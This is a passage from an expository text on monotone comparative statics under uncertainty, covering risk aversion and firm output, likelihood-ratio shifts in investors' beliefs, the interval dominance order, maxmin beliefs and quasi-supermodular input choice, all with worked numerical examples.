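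The gain at the high price shrinks by 19%, but the loss at the low price shrinks by only 14%. The break-even odds of a high price against a low one rise from 15.6 to 16.6, passing the actual odds of 16. This violates signed-ratio monotonicity, the condition that break-even odds never rise with the parameter.

### Risk aversion that rises with wealth

This happens because the firm becomes more risk-averse as its profit z rises. Its *absolute risk aversion*, −u″/u′, equals 1/(10 − z). With a profit of 0, the firm would pay 1.18 to avoid a coin toss that adds or subtracts 5, and with a profit of 5, it would pay 2.07.

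Economists more often assume *decreasing absolute risk aversion*, meaning that −u″/u′ never rises with wealth. *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion* (Crawford 1991) lists several equivalent definitions. One is that the sure gain a person considers equal to a given gamble never falls as they become richer. Another is that utility at a lower wealth, as a function of the gamble's outcome, is a concave transformation of utility at a higher wealth. A firm with utility ln(30 + z), which has this property, would pay up to 0.42 to avoid the coin toss at a profit of 0 and up to 0.36 at a profit of 5.

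We can split the fall in cost into two parts to see how risk aversion affects output. Cutting the unit cost by 0.9 saves 0.9 on one unit and 1.8 on two. This is the same as giving the firm a lump sum of 0.9 at either output, plus another 0.9 if it makes the second unit. The table shows the break-even odds for the second unit after each part.

| Break-even odds | Utility z − z²/20 | Utility ln(30 + z) |
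|---|---|---|
| Unit cost 11 | 15.6 | 6.23 |
| Unit cost 11 and a lump sum of 0.9 | 19.4 | 6.00 |
| Unit cost 10.1 | 16.6 | 4.35 |

The extra saving on the second unit makes that unit more attractive at either price, so it lowers the break-even odds in both columns. The lump sum makes the first firm more averse to risk and the second firm less so. The first firm's added risk aversion raises its break-even odds by more than the extra saving lowers them.

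Increasing absolute risk aversion makes this reversal possible but does not guarantee it. With the utility z − z²/40, absolute risk aversion still increases, but more slowly, and the break-even odds fall from 6.25 to 4.94 when the unit cost falls from 11 to 10.1.

### Assumptions on cost, demand and risk

Quah and Strulovici give general conditions (Proposition 2) under which a fall in cost cannot reduce output. Let C(x, θ) be the total cost of x units, and let P(x, s) be the price at which the firm can sell x units in state s. Profit is

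Π(x, θ, s) = xP(x, s) − C(x, θ).

The result has three assumptions, in which "rises" and "falls" allow for no change.

1. Cost rises with output and falls with θ, and the extra cost of moving from a lower output to a higher one also falls with θ.
2. Price falls with output and rises with the state, and ln P has increasing differences in output and the state.
3. Utility is twice differentiable and strictly increasing in profit, with decreasing absolute risk aversion.

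Under these assumptions, the utility gains from choosing the higher of any two outputs satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity across any two states. Expected utility therefore has single crossing differences for any probabilities of the states, so the best output rises with θ. The firm in the example meets the assumptions on cost and demand but fails the third.

The first assumption requires total cost to fall as well as marginal cost. A firm with utility ln(30 + z) faces the prices in the example, 15 and 1, with odds of 6.4 to 1 in favour of 15. At a unit cost of 11, it makes two units. If it must pay a fee of 2 for a process that lowers the unit cost to 10.9, it makes one. The fee exceeds the saving, so the firm is poorer and more risk-averse, and the added risk aversion outweighs the small fall in marginal cost.

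The second assumption means that in a higher state, the price is higher and an expansion of output lowers it by no larger a proportion. Suppose that in a weak market the firm can sell one unit at 10 or two at 8 each, and that in a strong market these prices double. Expanding output lowers the price by 2 in the weak market and 4 in the strong one, but this is 20% in both, so the assumption holds. In the 2010 version of their paper, Quah and Strulovici point out that assuming increasing differences for P itself would be more restrictive, and this example does not satisfy that stronger assumption.

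This assumption ensures that if a higher output raises profit in one state, it also does so in every higher state. Write x for the lower output and x′ for the higher one. The gain in revenue is

x′P(x′, s) − xP(x, s) = [x′P(x′, s)/P(x, s) − x] P(x, s).

The higher output costs at least as much to produce, so if it does not reduce profit, it does not reduce revenue either, and the bracket is nonnegative. In a higher state, P(x, s) and the price ratio P(x′, s)/P(x, s) are both at least as large, so the gain in revenue is too. The cost of the extra output is the same in every state, so the gain in profit is also at least as large.

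Without this assumption, decreasing absolute risk aversion can have the opposite effect. Suppose one unit sells for 6 in a weak market and 12 in a strong one, while two units sell for 5 each in the weak market and 6.5 each in the strong one. With a unit cost of 3 and a fixed cost of 1, profits are as follows.

| Profit | One unit | Two units |
|---|---|---|
| Weak market | 2 | 3 |
| Strong market | 8 | 6 |

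The higher output now raises profit in the weak market and lowers it in the strong one, so it is the safer choice. If utility is ln z and the weak market has probability 0.45, the firm makes two units. If the fixed cost disappears, every profit rises by 1 and the firm makes one unit instead, because a richer firm is more willing to take the risk of the lower output.

### From risk aversion to signed-ratio monotonicity

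The central step of the proof concerns two pairs of profits, a₁ < a₂ and b₁ < b₂, with a₁ ≤ b₁ and a₂ ≤ b₂. Quah and Strulovici show (Lemma 2) that under decreasing absolute risk aversion, for every lump sum w ≥ 0,

[u(a₂) − u(a₁)] / [u(b₂) − u(b₁)] ≥ [u(a₂ + w) − u(a₁ + w)] / [u(b₂ + w) − u(b₁ + w)].

In words, a lump sum reduces the utility difference between the lower pair by at least as large a proportion as it reduces the difference between the higher pair. With utility ln(30 + z) and a lump sum of 0.9, the difference between −20 and −10 shrinks by 6.1%, and the difference between 4 and 8 shrinks by 2.4%.

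To prove this, let w increase. The utility difference between the lower pair changes at the proportional rate

[u′(a₂ + w) − u′(a₁ + w)] / [u(a₂ + w) − u(a₁ + w)].

If we plot marginal utility against utility, this rate is the slope of the line joining two points on the graph. The slope of the graph itself is u″/u′, which is minus the absolute risk aversion. Under decreasing absolute risk aversion, this slope never falls as utility rises, so the graph is convex, and so the slope of the line joining the lower pair is no greater than that of the line joining the higher pair. The numerator of the ratio therefore never grows proportionally faster than the denominator, and the ratio cannot rise with w.

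For ln(30 + z), marginal utility is e^(−u), which is convex in u. For the firm whose output fell, marginal utility is √(1 − u/5), which is concave in u, so the inequality reverses.

Now suppose that, at some θ, the higher output x′ reduces profit in one state and increases it in another. By the assumption on demand, the losing state must be the lower one. Call the two states L and H. Because profit at a given output also rises with the state,

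Π(x′, θ, L) < Π(x, θ, L) ≤ Π(x, θ, H) < Π(x′, θ, H).

Both profits in the losing state are therefore lower than both profits in the gaining state, as the lemma requires. In the example, the profits are −20 and −10 at the low price and 4 and 8 at the high price.

Suppose a rise in θ saves the firm w at output x and w + k at output x′, where k ≥ 0 by the assumption on cost. Neither amount depends on the state. By the lemma, adding w to all four profits cannot raise the ratio of the utility loss in L to the utility gain in H. Adding k to the two profits from x′ makes the loss no larger and the gain no smaller, so it cannot raise the ratio either. The ratio therefore never rises with θ, so signed-ratio monotonicity holds.

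A more general version (Lemma 3) lets the parameter's effect on profit vary with the state. The parameter may add more to profit in lower states if utility is concave, and in higher states if utility is convex. The lemma would therefore cover a risk-averse firm whose cost saving is larger when demand is weak, if the other conditions still hold.

### Firms that like risk, and objectives with several peaks

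The proof does not require the firm to be risk averse. A firm with utility e^z seeks risk, but it satisfies the third assumption because its absolute risk aversion is −1 at every level of profit. A firm with utility e^z − e^(−z) also satisfies it, and this firm avoids risk when it makes a loss and seeks risk when it makes a profit. The opposite pattern, seeking risk over losses and avoiding it over gains, violates the assumption because absolute risk aversion goes from negative to positive as profit rises. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this pattern in 1979, so the assumption excludes some behaviour that researchers have observed.

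The firm's objective need not be concave either. Output may come in large batches, or marginal cost may fall over some range, so that expected utility has several peaks. The proof compares only two outputs at a time, so it does not depend on the shape of the objective between them.

Decreasing absolute risk aversion is necessary if the conclusion must also hold for falls in fixed cost under every distribution of prices. A firm that can either shut down or make one unit chooses between a sure profit and a gamble, and a fall in fixed cost adds the same amount to every outcome. The comparison of risk attitudes by Curello and colleagues implies that every gamble the firm accepts remains acceptable as it becomes richer if and only if its absolute risk aversion never increases. The earlier example with utility z − z²/40 showed that output can rise after a particular fall in unit cost without this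 property.

### Earlier results by Sandmo and Milgrom

The best-known forerunner is Sandmo (1971), in *On the theory of the competitive firm under price uncertainty*, which studies a firm that takes an unknown price p as given. The derivative of expected utility is zero at the firm's best output:

E[u′(π)(p − C′(x))] = 0,

where E denotes the average over prices and π is profit. If every possible price rises by the same small amount, the left side changes at the rate

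E[u′(π)] + x E[u″(π)(p − C′(x))].

The first term is positive because a higher price makes an extra unit more profitable. The second term reflects the firm's greater wealth. Let r be the firm's absolute risk aversion at each price, and let r̄ be its value when price equals marginal cost. With decreasing absolute risk aversion, r is at most r̄ at higher prices and at least r̄ at lower ones, so r(p − C′) never exceeds r̄(p − C′). Multiply both sides by u′ and average. The right side is then zero by the condition for the best output, so the average of ru′(p − C′) is at most zero. Since u″ = −ru′, the second term is nonnegative, and output rises.

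Raising every price by some amount has the same effect on profit as lowering marginal cost by that amount, so Quah and Strulovici's result includes this one. The firm in the opening example therefore has a supply curve that slopes downward over some range. If its unit cost stayed at 11 and the two prices rose to 15.9 and 1.9, it would also cut output from two units to one.

Hurley (2016), in *Slutsky, Let Me Introduce You to Arrow-Pratt*, reviews Sandmo's other results. Higher fixed costs reduce output when absolute risk aversion is decreasing and raise it when absolute risk aversion is increasing. Without uncertainty, fixed costs would not affect the output of a firm that stays open. A change in the rate of a profits tax is not equivalent to a lump sum, because the amount taken varies with the state. Its effect depends on relative risk aversion, which is absolute risk aversion multiplied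 by profit. A higher tax rate reduces output if relative risk aversion is decreasing and raises it if relative risk aversion is increasing.

Hurley observes that Sandmo used his assumption of risk aversion only to guarantee a unique best output, a step that Quah and Strulovici's method makes unnecessary. Hurley also shows that the results depend on treating costs and revenue as parts of a single sum. If the firm pays its costs now and earns its revenue later, a rise in fixed costs also changes how much it values money now relative to money later. Its output may then respond differently, even if its attitude to risk satisfies the usual condition.

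A different approach comes from Milgrom (1994), in *Comparing Optima*, which shows that many conclusions derived for a linear benefit also hold when the benefit is nonlinear. Quah and Strulovici apply it to a firm whose price is P̄(x) + s, so that the unknown state adds the same amount to the price at every output. The firm's revenue is then a known part, y = xP̄(x), plus sx. If we treat x and y as separate variables for the moment, expected utility is

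W(x, y, θ) = E[u(y + sx − C(x, θ))].

The ratio of W's derivatives, W_x/W_y, is the sure revenue the firm would give up to produce slightly more. It equals minus the slope of an indifference curve in x and y. If this ratio rises with θ at every x and y, Milgrom's theorem implies that the best output rises too, whatever the shape of the known part of demand.

To check that it rises, suppose the ratio equals α at some θ. Then

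E[u′(y + sx − C(x, θ))(s − C_x(x, θ) − α)] = 0.

The ratio is at least α at higher values of θ if this average is a single-crossing function of θ. In each state, the sign of the term depends on s − C_x − α, which rises as marginal cost falls. We can verify signed-ratio monotonicity by comparing a state where the term is negative with a higher state where it is positive. As θ rises, the magnitude of s − C_x − α falls in the lower state relative to the higher one. Lower total cost also makes the firm richer in both states, and under decreasing absolute risk aversion its marginal utility falls proportionally more in the lower state. Both changes shrink the negative term relative to the positive one.

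Milgrom's approach therefore still requires a condition on averages, which decreasing absolute risk aversion again ensures. The approach also relies on summarising the known part of demand in a single number, y. Quah and Strulovici's result allows both the level of the price and its response to output to vary with the state.

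## An investor whose beliefs become more favourable

An investor hears good news about an asset. The parameter θ now stands for how good the news is, and it affects only the probabilities of the possible returns.

Good news in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance can lead the investor to buy less. The table gives the gain from investing more in each of three states.

| | Low | Middle | High | Expected gain |
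|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from investing more | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | |
| Probability before the news | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Probability after the news | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The news moves all the probability of the middle state to the high one, so the state is at least as likely as before to exceed any given level. But the expected gain from investing more turns from positive to negative. Someone who knew the state would invest less if it were low and more if it were middle or high, so the gain is a single-crossing function of the state. However, the function is not nondecreasing, because it falls from 2 in the middle state to 0.5 in the high one.

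Risk aversion can produce a hump of this kind. Suppose an investor with wealth of 100 can hold cash or buy an asset that will either halve, double or grow tenfold in value. The investor's utility from a final wealth of c is −100/c.

| | Halves | Doubles | Grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final wealth with 50 invested | 75 | 150 | 550 |
| Final wealth with 100 invested | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Utility gain from investing 100 | −0.667 | 0.167 | 0.082 |

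Investing 100 instead of 50 adds 450 to final wealth if the asset grows tenfold and only 50 if it doubles. It adds less utility in the tenfold case because the investor would already have 550 after investing only 50. If the asset halves with probability 0.15 and otherwise doubles, the average gain in utility from investing the larger amount is 0.042. If it grows tenfold instead of doubling, the average gain is −0.030. When the investor can choose any amount up to 100, the best investment falls from about 88 to about 65.

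To see when this can happen, let m be initial wealth, r the gross return on a safe asset, s the return on the risky one and x the amount invested in the risky one. Final wealth is c = mr + x(s − r), and a little more investment adds (s − r)u′(c) to utility. As s rises, this marginal gain changes at the rate

u′(c)[1 − R(c) + R(c)mr/c],

where R(c) is the investor's relative risk aversion at final wealth c. If R never exceeds 1, the rate is positive at every return, so the payoff has increasing differences and first-order dominance is enough. The investor in the example has R = 2, and the marginal gain starts to fall once final wealth is more than twice what the safe asset would have provided.

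### Likelihood ratios around the crossing point

Athey (2002), in *Monotone Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty*, shows that a monotone likelihood ratio shift rules out such reversals (Lemma 5). Let d(s) be the gain from the higher action, which is negative below some state s₀ and nonnegative from s₀ upwards. Let ℓ(s) be the new probability of state s divided by the old one, and assume that all these probabilities are positive. If ℓ(s) never falls as the state rises, then in every state

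d(s)ℓ(s) ≥ d(s)ℓ(s₀).

Below s₀, the ratio is at most ℓ(s₀) and multiplies a loss. Above s₀, it is at least ℓ(s₀) and multiplies a gain. Multiplying both sides by the old probabilities and adding up gives

new average gain ≥ ℓ(s₀) × old average gain.

An average gain that was nonnegative therefore stays nonnegative, and a positive one stays positive. With gains of −1, 2 and 0.5, changing the probabilities from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 raises the average gain from 0.35 to 0.65. The news in the opening example does not satisfy the assumption, because it removes all the weight from the middle state and none from the low state.

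This is the classical result that also follows from signed-ratio monotonicity, as the discussion of sign changes showed.

### Minimal pairs of conditions

Athey's Theorem 2 assumes that the payoff has single crossing differences in the action and the state, and that the probabilities p(s | θ) are log-supermodular. Together these assumptions ensure that the average payoff has single crossing differences in the action and θ, so the best choice from any feasible set rises with θ. If the probabilities are not log-supermodular, the conclusion fails for some payoff with single crossing differences, and if the payoff does not have single crossing differences, the conclusion fails for some log-supermodular probabilities. Athey calls two such assumptions a *minimal pair of sufficient conditions*, because neither can be relaxed unless the other is strengthened.

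The proof of the converse uses test functions. The earlier change from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 is a first-order improvement, but it increases the weight of the middle state relative to the high one. We can choose a payoff whose gains are negligible outside those two states, say −0.01, −1 and 1.1. The gain crosses zero once, and its average falls from 0.026 to −0.172. The low state has a small loss rather than a gain of zero because zero followed by a loss would violate single crossing. With a continuum of states, the same construction replaces the two states with narrow bands of states.

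If instead the payoff violates single crossing, some higher action does better than a lower one in one state but worse in a higher state. An investor who puts almost all the weight on the lower state before the news and on the higher state after it will switch to the lower action, even though this change in beliefs is a likelihood ratio shift.

Increasing differences and first-order dominance form another pair like the one in Theorem 2. As Dziewulski and Quah note in their work on investors with several beliefs, the average of every payoff with increasing differences has increasing differences in the action and θ if and only if higher values of θ bring first-order improvements in beliefs. First-order dominance is therefore enough in the portfolio problem if relative risk aversion is at most 1, but an economist who assumes nothing about risk aversion has to assume more about the news.

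We also learn little about one particular investor from a minimal pair. In the test above, the investor loses 100 times as much in the middle state as in the low one, and an economist may have good reason to exclude such a payoff. Each such restriction on payoffs can allow a weaker condition on beliefs.

### Investment in general and the portfolio problem

Athey's Proposition 3 applies the theorem to a general investment problem. An investor chooses x, earns π(x, s) in state s, and has a utility function u that increases with earnings. If π has single crossing differences in x and s, so does u(π(x, s)), because u does not change the ranking of two investments in any state. A likelihood ratio shift towards higher states therefore raises investment whatever the investor's attitude to risk.

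The same reasoning applies when the news also makes the investor less risk-averse, provided that earnings from a given investment never fall as the state rises. As with the firm whose costs fell, lower risk aversion then shrinks the utility loss in a losing state relative to the utility gain in a higher state where the investor gains. The likelihood ratio shift also lowers the relative weight of the losing state, so signed-ratio monotonicity holds.

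In the portfolio problem, the likelihood ratio need not be monotone, because the crossing point is the same for every investor. For any utility function and any two holdings, the larger holding is better if the risky return exceeds the safe return and worse if it falls short. The proof of Lemma 5 compares each likelihood ratio only with the ratio at the crossing point, so the ratios can rise and fall on either side of that point. It is enough that some number is at least as large as every ratio for returns below the safe return and no larger than any ratio for returns above it.

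In the following example, the risky asset returns less than the safe one in two states and more in the other two.

| Return relative to the safe asset | −20% | −10% | +10% | +20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| New probability | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.83 |

The ratios fall, rise and fall again, but they are all at most 0.8 in the losing states and at least 0.8 in the gaining states. Every investor who prefers more money to less, including one who likes risk, therefore holds at least as much of the risky asset as before. This holds even though the new beliefs do not first-order dominate the old ones, because the chance of the best return has fallen from 0.3 to 0.25.

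### Gains with a single peak

Athey also gives a weaker condition on beliefs for gains that have a single peak as well as a single crossing. Let F(s, θ) be the probability that the state is at most s. The condition requires F, rather than the probabilities of individual states, to be log-supermodular, which means that F(s, θ′)/F(s, θ) never falls as s rises, for θ′ > θ. Every likelihood ratio shift satisfies this condition. The condition in turn implies first-order dominance, because the ratio is 1 at the highest state and so at most 1 everywhere else.

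The proof rewrites the average gain using the changes in d from one state to the next. With states numbered from 1 to n,

average gain = d(n) − Σ F(i, θ)[d(i + 1) − d(i)],

where the sum runs over every state except the highest. Let ρ be the ratio F(s, θ′)/F(s, θ) at the peak. Below the peak, d is rising and the ratio is at most ρ. Above the peak, d is falling and the ratio is at least ρ. Replacing every ratio by ρ therefore cannot reduce the sum, which gives

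new average gain ≥ (1 − ρ)d(n) + ρ × old average gain.

If the old average is nonnegative, some state must have a nonnegative gain, and single crossing implies that the highest state does too. Both terms on the right are then nonnegative.

With gains of −1, 2 and 0.5, changing the probabilities from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 raises the average gain from 0.35 to 0.95, although the change is not a likelihood ratio shift. The ratios of the new cumulative probabilities to the old ones are 0.5, 1 and 1, which never fall, as the condition requires. In the opening example, the ratios are 1, 0.6 and 1, so the condition fails.

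In the portfolio problem, the marginal gain often has a single peak. If an investor's relative risk aversion is a constant above 1, the marginal gain's rate of change turns from positive to negative at most once as the return rises. Without a single peak, the condition is too weak to ensure that a positive average gain stays positive. For example, when the probabilities of three returns change from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, gains of −1, −3 and 5 cross zero only once, but their average falls from 0.2 to −0.2.

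### The interval dominance order

Single crossing differences can fail in simple investment problems. *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order* (Quah and Strulovici, 2009) replaces them with a weaker ordinal condition. One of its examples is a firm that builds capacity before it knows demand. The price is 1, each unit of capacity costs 0.2, and the firm never makes more than it can sell. In the version below, demand is either 4 units, which cost 0.1 each to make, or 5 units, which cost 0.7 each.

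| Profit at capacity | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand of 4 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Demand of 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The best capacity rises from 4 when demand is low to 5 when demand is high. But 7 is better than 3 when demand is low and worse when demand is high, which violates single crossing differences. The violation would matter if the firm had to choose between 3 and 7, but not if it can also choose the capacities in between, because 4 is better than either when demand is low.

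The *interval dominance order* therefore ignores such comparisons. It compares two actions x′ < x″ only when, in the lower state, x″ is at least as good as every available action from x′ to x″. It then requires x″ to be at least as good as x′ in the higher state too, and strictly better if it was strictly better than x′ in the lower state. In the table, only the comparison of 3 with 4 meets the condition, and 4 is better than 3 in both states.

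Quah and Strulovici prove that this condition is sufficient for the set of best choices to rise whenever the feasible set is an interval of the available actions. It is also necessary if every interval contains a best action. When payoffs are smooth in the action, the condition holds if there is a positive, nondecreasing function α(x) such that the slope of the payoff in the higher state is at least α(x) times the slope in the lower state. If α is constant, the payoffs also have single crossing differences.

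If the payoffs in different states obey interval dominance, a likelihood ratio shift in beliefs towards higher states raises the best choice, and the average payoffs before and after the shift also obey interval dominance. The same shifts preserve single crossing differences. In the example, a firm that maximises expected profit builds 4 units if the probability of high demand is below 2/3 and 5 if it is above. A firm with a different attitude to risk may switch at another probability, but as long as its utility increases with profit, it never builds less when high demand becomes more likely, because interval dominance depends only on how payoffs are ranked.

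The proof of Lemma 5 does not work here because the gain from choosing x″ over x′ may change sign several times across states. Quah and Strulovici instead add up this gain over all states above a cut-off, weighted by the old probabilities. They show that the total is nonnegative for every cut-off if, under those probabilities, x″ was on average at least as good as every action from x′ to x″.

Suppose the total were negative for the states from s̄ upwards. Let x̄ be the best action between x′ and x″ in state s̄. By interval dominance, x̄ is at least as good as x′ in all higher states and at least as good as x″ in all lower ones. From s̄ upwards, x′ does better than x″ in total by assumption, so x̄ does too. On average x̄ would then be better than x″, which contradicts the starting point.

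A likelihood ratio shift multiplies the weighted gains by a nondecreasing ratio. Any such ratio is the sum of a constant and increases that each apply to all states above some cut-off. Each of these pieces contributes a nonnegative amount, so x″ remains at least as good as x′ after the shift.

This result needs no assumption about the shape of the average payoff. Quah and Strulovici contrast it with a theorem by Ormiston and Schlee (1993), which requires the average payoff to be single-peaked. The average is single-peaked if the payoff in each state is concave, but it may not be if the payoffs are merely single-peaked, as the example of the three halls showed. If each payoff is single-peaked and the peaks move right as the state rises, interval dominance holds even if the average has two peaks.

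In another of their examples, a firm decides when to launch a product while a rival prepares a similar one. The state is the rival's launch date. Waiting raises the firm's profit as long as it launches first, but if the rival launches first, the firm's profit falls to a level that depends on the rival's date. If the firm comes to believe that the rival will launch later, in the likelihood ratio sense, it launches later too. Single crossing differences hold if the profit from launching second never falls as the rival's date gets later, but interval dominance holds without any such restriction.

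### Decisions after a signal

Often the change in beliefs comes from a signal z that the investor observes before acting. Suppose higher states produce likelihood ratio shifts towards higher signals. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state s after signal z is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of z in that state. The prior therefore cancels when we divide the probability of s after a high signal by its probability after a low one, and the resulting ratio never falls as s rises. This means that a higher signal produces a likelihood ratio shift in beliefs towards higher states, whatever the prior. Under interval dominance, the investor then chooses a higher action.

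Quah and Strulovici use this to compare sources of information. Let G(z | s) be the probability that source G gives a signal of at most z in state s, and define H(z | s) likewise for source H. For each signal z from G, let T(z, s) be the signal from H with the same rank in state s, so that H(T(z, s) | s) = G(z | s). They call H *more accurate* than G if T(z, s) never falls as s rises. This criterion comes from the statistician Erich Lehmann. For example, suppose G reports the state plus an error and H reports the state plus half that error. Then T(z, s) = s + (z − s)/2, which rises with s.

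If payoffs obey interval dominance and G has the likelihood ratio property, a more accurate source gives at least as high an expected payoff for every prior. Lehmann had already proved this for single-peaked payoffs whose peaks rise with the state. David Blackwell's better-known criterion applies to all payoffs but ranks fewer pairs of sources.

Requiring H to be better for only one prior would not allow a weaker criterion. With a finite number of states, if H is at least as good as G for every payoff with single crossing differences at one prior that gives every state a positive probability, then the same is true at every such prior. This is because multiplying the payoffs in a state by a positive constant has the same effect as changing that state's probability, and does not change how the actions rank in that state.

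The result also applies to a fund manager who divides the pooled money of several investors between a safe asset and a risky one. The investors may disagree about probabilities and differ in risk aversion, but they all rank the portfolios the same way once they know the return. If the manager buys more of the risky asset after a higher signal, then with a more accurate source of signals the manager can adopt a rule that gives every investor at least as high an expected utility as before, calculated with that investor's own prior.

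### Investors who hold a set of beliefs

An investor may be unable to settle on one probability for each state. In the *maxmin* model of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), an investor holds a set of probability distributions and judges each action by its lowest expected payoff over the set. In *Comparative statics with linear objectives*, Dziewulski and Quah (2024) study what it means for such a set to become more favourable.

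Beliefs could be defined as more favourable when every distribution in the new set dominates some distribution in the old one. Dziewulski and Quah prove that, for closed and convex sets, this holds exactly when the lowest expected value of every nondecreasing function of the state rises. A maxmin investor who holds an asset that pays more in higher states therefore feels better off, but does not necessarily buy more of it.

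An example with two actions and three states shows this. The lower action pays 5, 5 and 21 in the three states, and the higher one pays 0, 8 and 24, so the gain from choosing the higher action is −5, 3 and 3. The old set of beliefs contains two distributions and all their mixtures, and the new set contains only one distribution.

| Probabilities of the three states | Lower action | Higher action |
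|---|---|---|
| Old: 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 9 | 8 |
| Old: 0.25, 0.625, 0.125 | 7 | 8 |
| Lowest value over the old set | 7 | 8 |
| New: 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 13 | 12 |

The new distribution dominates the first old one, so the news is good by this definition, and the value of both actions rises. But the investor switches from the higher action to the lower one, because the news removes the second old distribution, which had made the lower action look worse.

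To exclude this, Dziewulski and Quah use a stronger condition, which they call the *parallelogram property*. For any distribution λ in the old set and any λ′ in the new one, there must be a μ in the old set and a μ′ in the new set such that λ′ dominates μ, μ′ dominates λ, and λ + λ′ = μ + μ′. If each set contains one distribution, this reduces to ordinary first-order dominance. The property fails in the example because the only new distribution does not dominate the second old one.

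To see why the property works, let x′ be a higher action than x, and suppose the gain from x′ never falls as the state rises. Let λ be the worst old distribution for x and λ′ the worst new one for x′. Writing E for the expected payoff under a distribution, we have

E_λ(x) + E_λ′(x′) ≥ E_μ(x′) + E_μ′(x).

The two pairs of distributions have the same sum, so they give the same total for x. The left side adds the gain from x′ under λ′, and the right side adds the same gain under μ, which λ′ dominates. Since μ and μ′ need not be the worst distributions for their actions, the right side is at least the old value of x′ plus the new value of x. Rearranging shows that the value of x′ relative to x is at least as high after the news as before.

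For closed and convex sets, the parallelogram property is also necessary if this conclusion must hold for every payoff with increasing differences. Dziewulski and Quah show that it remains necessary even if the investor's objective need only have single crossing differences. An economist who wants a result for all payoffs with increasing differences therefore cannot assume less about beliefs by settling for the ordinal conclusion.

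The property can hold even when the investor knows little about an asset's returns. It holds if the investor knows only the expected return, considers every distribution with that mean possible, and learns that the mean is higher than previously thought. It also holds if the investor considers every distribution between a pessimistic one and an optimistic one possible, and both improve.

In the portfolio problem, a risk-averse maxmin investor whose set of beliefs improves in this way holds more of the risky asset if relative risk aversion is below 1. Some limit on risk aversion is needed, because a single belief is a special case of a set of beliefs, and the investor with a single belief and utility −100/c bought less after a first-order improvement. The conclusion extends to investors who give some weight to the best case as well as the worst. Dziewulski and Quah also consider a person saving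 for a second period with uncertain income. If beliefs about that income improve in the same sense, the person saves less. This holds for any concave utility function.

In a related model by Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, a person has one benchmark belief but does not fully trust it. For every distribution, the person adds an action's expected payoff to a penalty that grows with the distribution's distance from the benchmark, and judges the action by the lowest total. The distance is *relative entropy*, the average under the alternative distribution of the logarithm of its probability ratio to the benchmark. Dziewulski and Quah prove that if the payoff has increasing differences in the action and the state, and the benchmark shifts upward in the monotone likelihood ratio order as θ rises, then the objective has increasing differences in the action and θ. If the person trusted the benchmark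 completely, a first-order improvement in it would be enough for this result.

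## A firm choosing two inputs before it knows the state

When a firm chooses several inputs at once, Milgrom and Shannon's theorem also requires the payoff to be quasi-supermodular, so that an input worth adding on its own stays worth adding when the firm uses the others. Like single crossing, this is a condition on rankings, and it can hold in every state but fail for the average payoff. In the table, the firm chooses whether to use each of two inputs, and the states are equally likely.

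| Payoff | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| State B | 0 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In state A, each input adds 3 to the firm's payoff if used alone and 1 if added to the other. In state B, each input lowers the payoff by 2, whether or not the other is used. Both payoffs are quasi-supermodular, and a firm that knew the state would use both inputs in A and neither in B. If the states are equally likely, each input raises the expected payoff by 0.5 if used alone but lowers it by 0.5 if added to the other, so a firm that doesn't know the state would use exactly one.

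This affects how the firm responds to prices. Suppose the firm receives a subsidy of 0.1 for using the second input, and therefore uses only that one. Adding a subsidy of 0.2 for the first input makes the average payoffs 0 for using neither input, 0.7 for the first alone, 0.6 for the second alone and 0.3 for both. The firm switches from the second input to the first. A firm that knew the state would not have changed its choice.

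Risk aversion can produce payoffs like these even when each input's effect on profit doesn't depend on the other. Suppose each input adds 3 to profit in A and subtracts 2 in B, and the firm's utility equals its profit up to 3, with each further unit of profit adding only a third of a unit of utility. The utilities are then those in the table. Because both inputs raise profit in A and lower it in B, a firm that already uses one doubles both its profit in A and its loss in B by adding the other.

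The payoff in A violates supermodularity because both inputs together earn 4, less than the 3 + 3 they earn separately. The payoff in B is supermodular because the losses add up. *Nash equilibria of quasisupermodular games* (Yu, 2024) gives a similar example, in which adding a supermodular function to a quasi-supermodular one destroys quasi-supermodularity. Any violation of supermodularity makes such an example possible. If an input adds more alone than beside the other, we can construct a second, equally likely state in which it loses a fixed amount between those two gains. On average, the input is then worth adding alone but not beside the other.

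If the payoff in every state is supermodular, so is the average, and the problem disappears. But *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (2019) shows that when the firm must choose from an arbitrary collection of lotteries over input combinations, its best choice may fail to rise even though the underlying payoff is supermodular. In the usual case, where the firm can also choose the combinations themselves without randomising, monotone conclusions still hold in the weaker set order that places {2, 4} above {1, 3}.

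### The exact condition for every belief

Supermodularity in every state is more than we need for a given set of states. Athey's 1998 paper characterises the payoffs whose average is quasi-supermodular, using a condition called *l-supermodularity*. Let g(s) be the amount that the first input adds in state s when the firm uses it alone, and h(s) the amount it adds beside the second. The condition requires a positive number λ, the same in every state, such that

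h(s) ≥ λg(s) for every s.

The second input must satisfy the same condition, possibly with a different λ. For general vectors x and y, the condition is

v(x ∨ y, s) − v(y, s) ≥ λ[v(x, s) − v(x ∧ y, s)],

where λ may depend on x and y but not on the state. Supermodularity is the case in which λ = 1 always works.

The condition is sufficient because the inequality still holds when we average both sides. If the average of g is nonnegative, the average of h is too, and if the average of g is positive, so is the average of h. In the example, no λ satisfies the condition in both states. State A requires 1 ≥ 3λ, so λ can be at most 1/3, and state B requires −2 ≥ −2λ, so λ must be at least 1.

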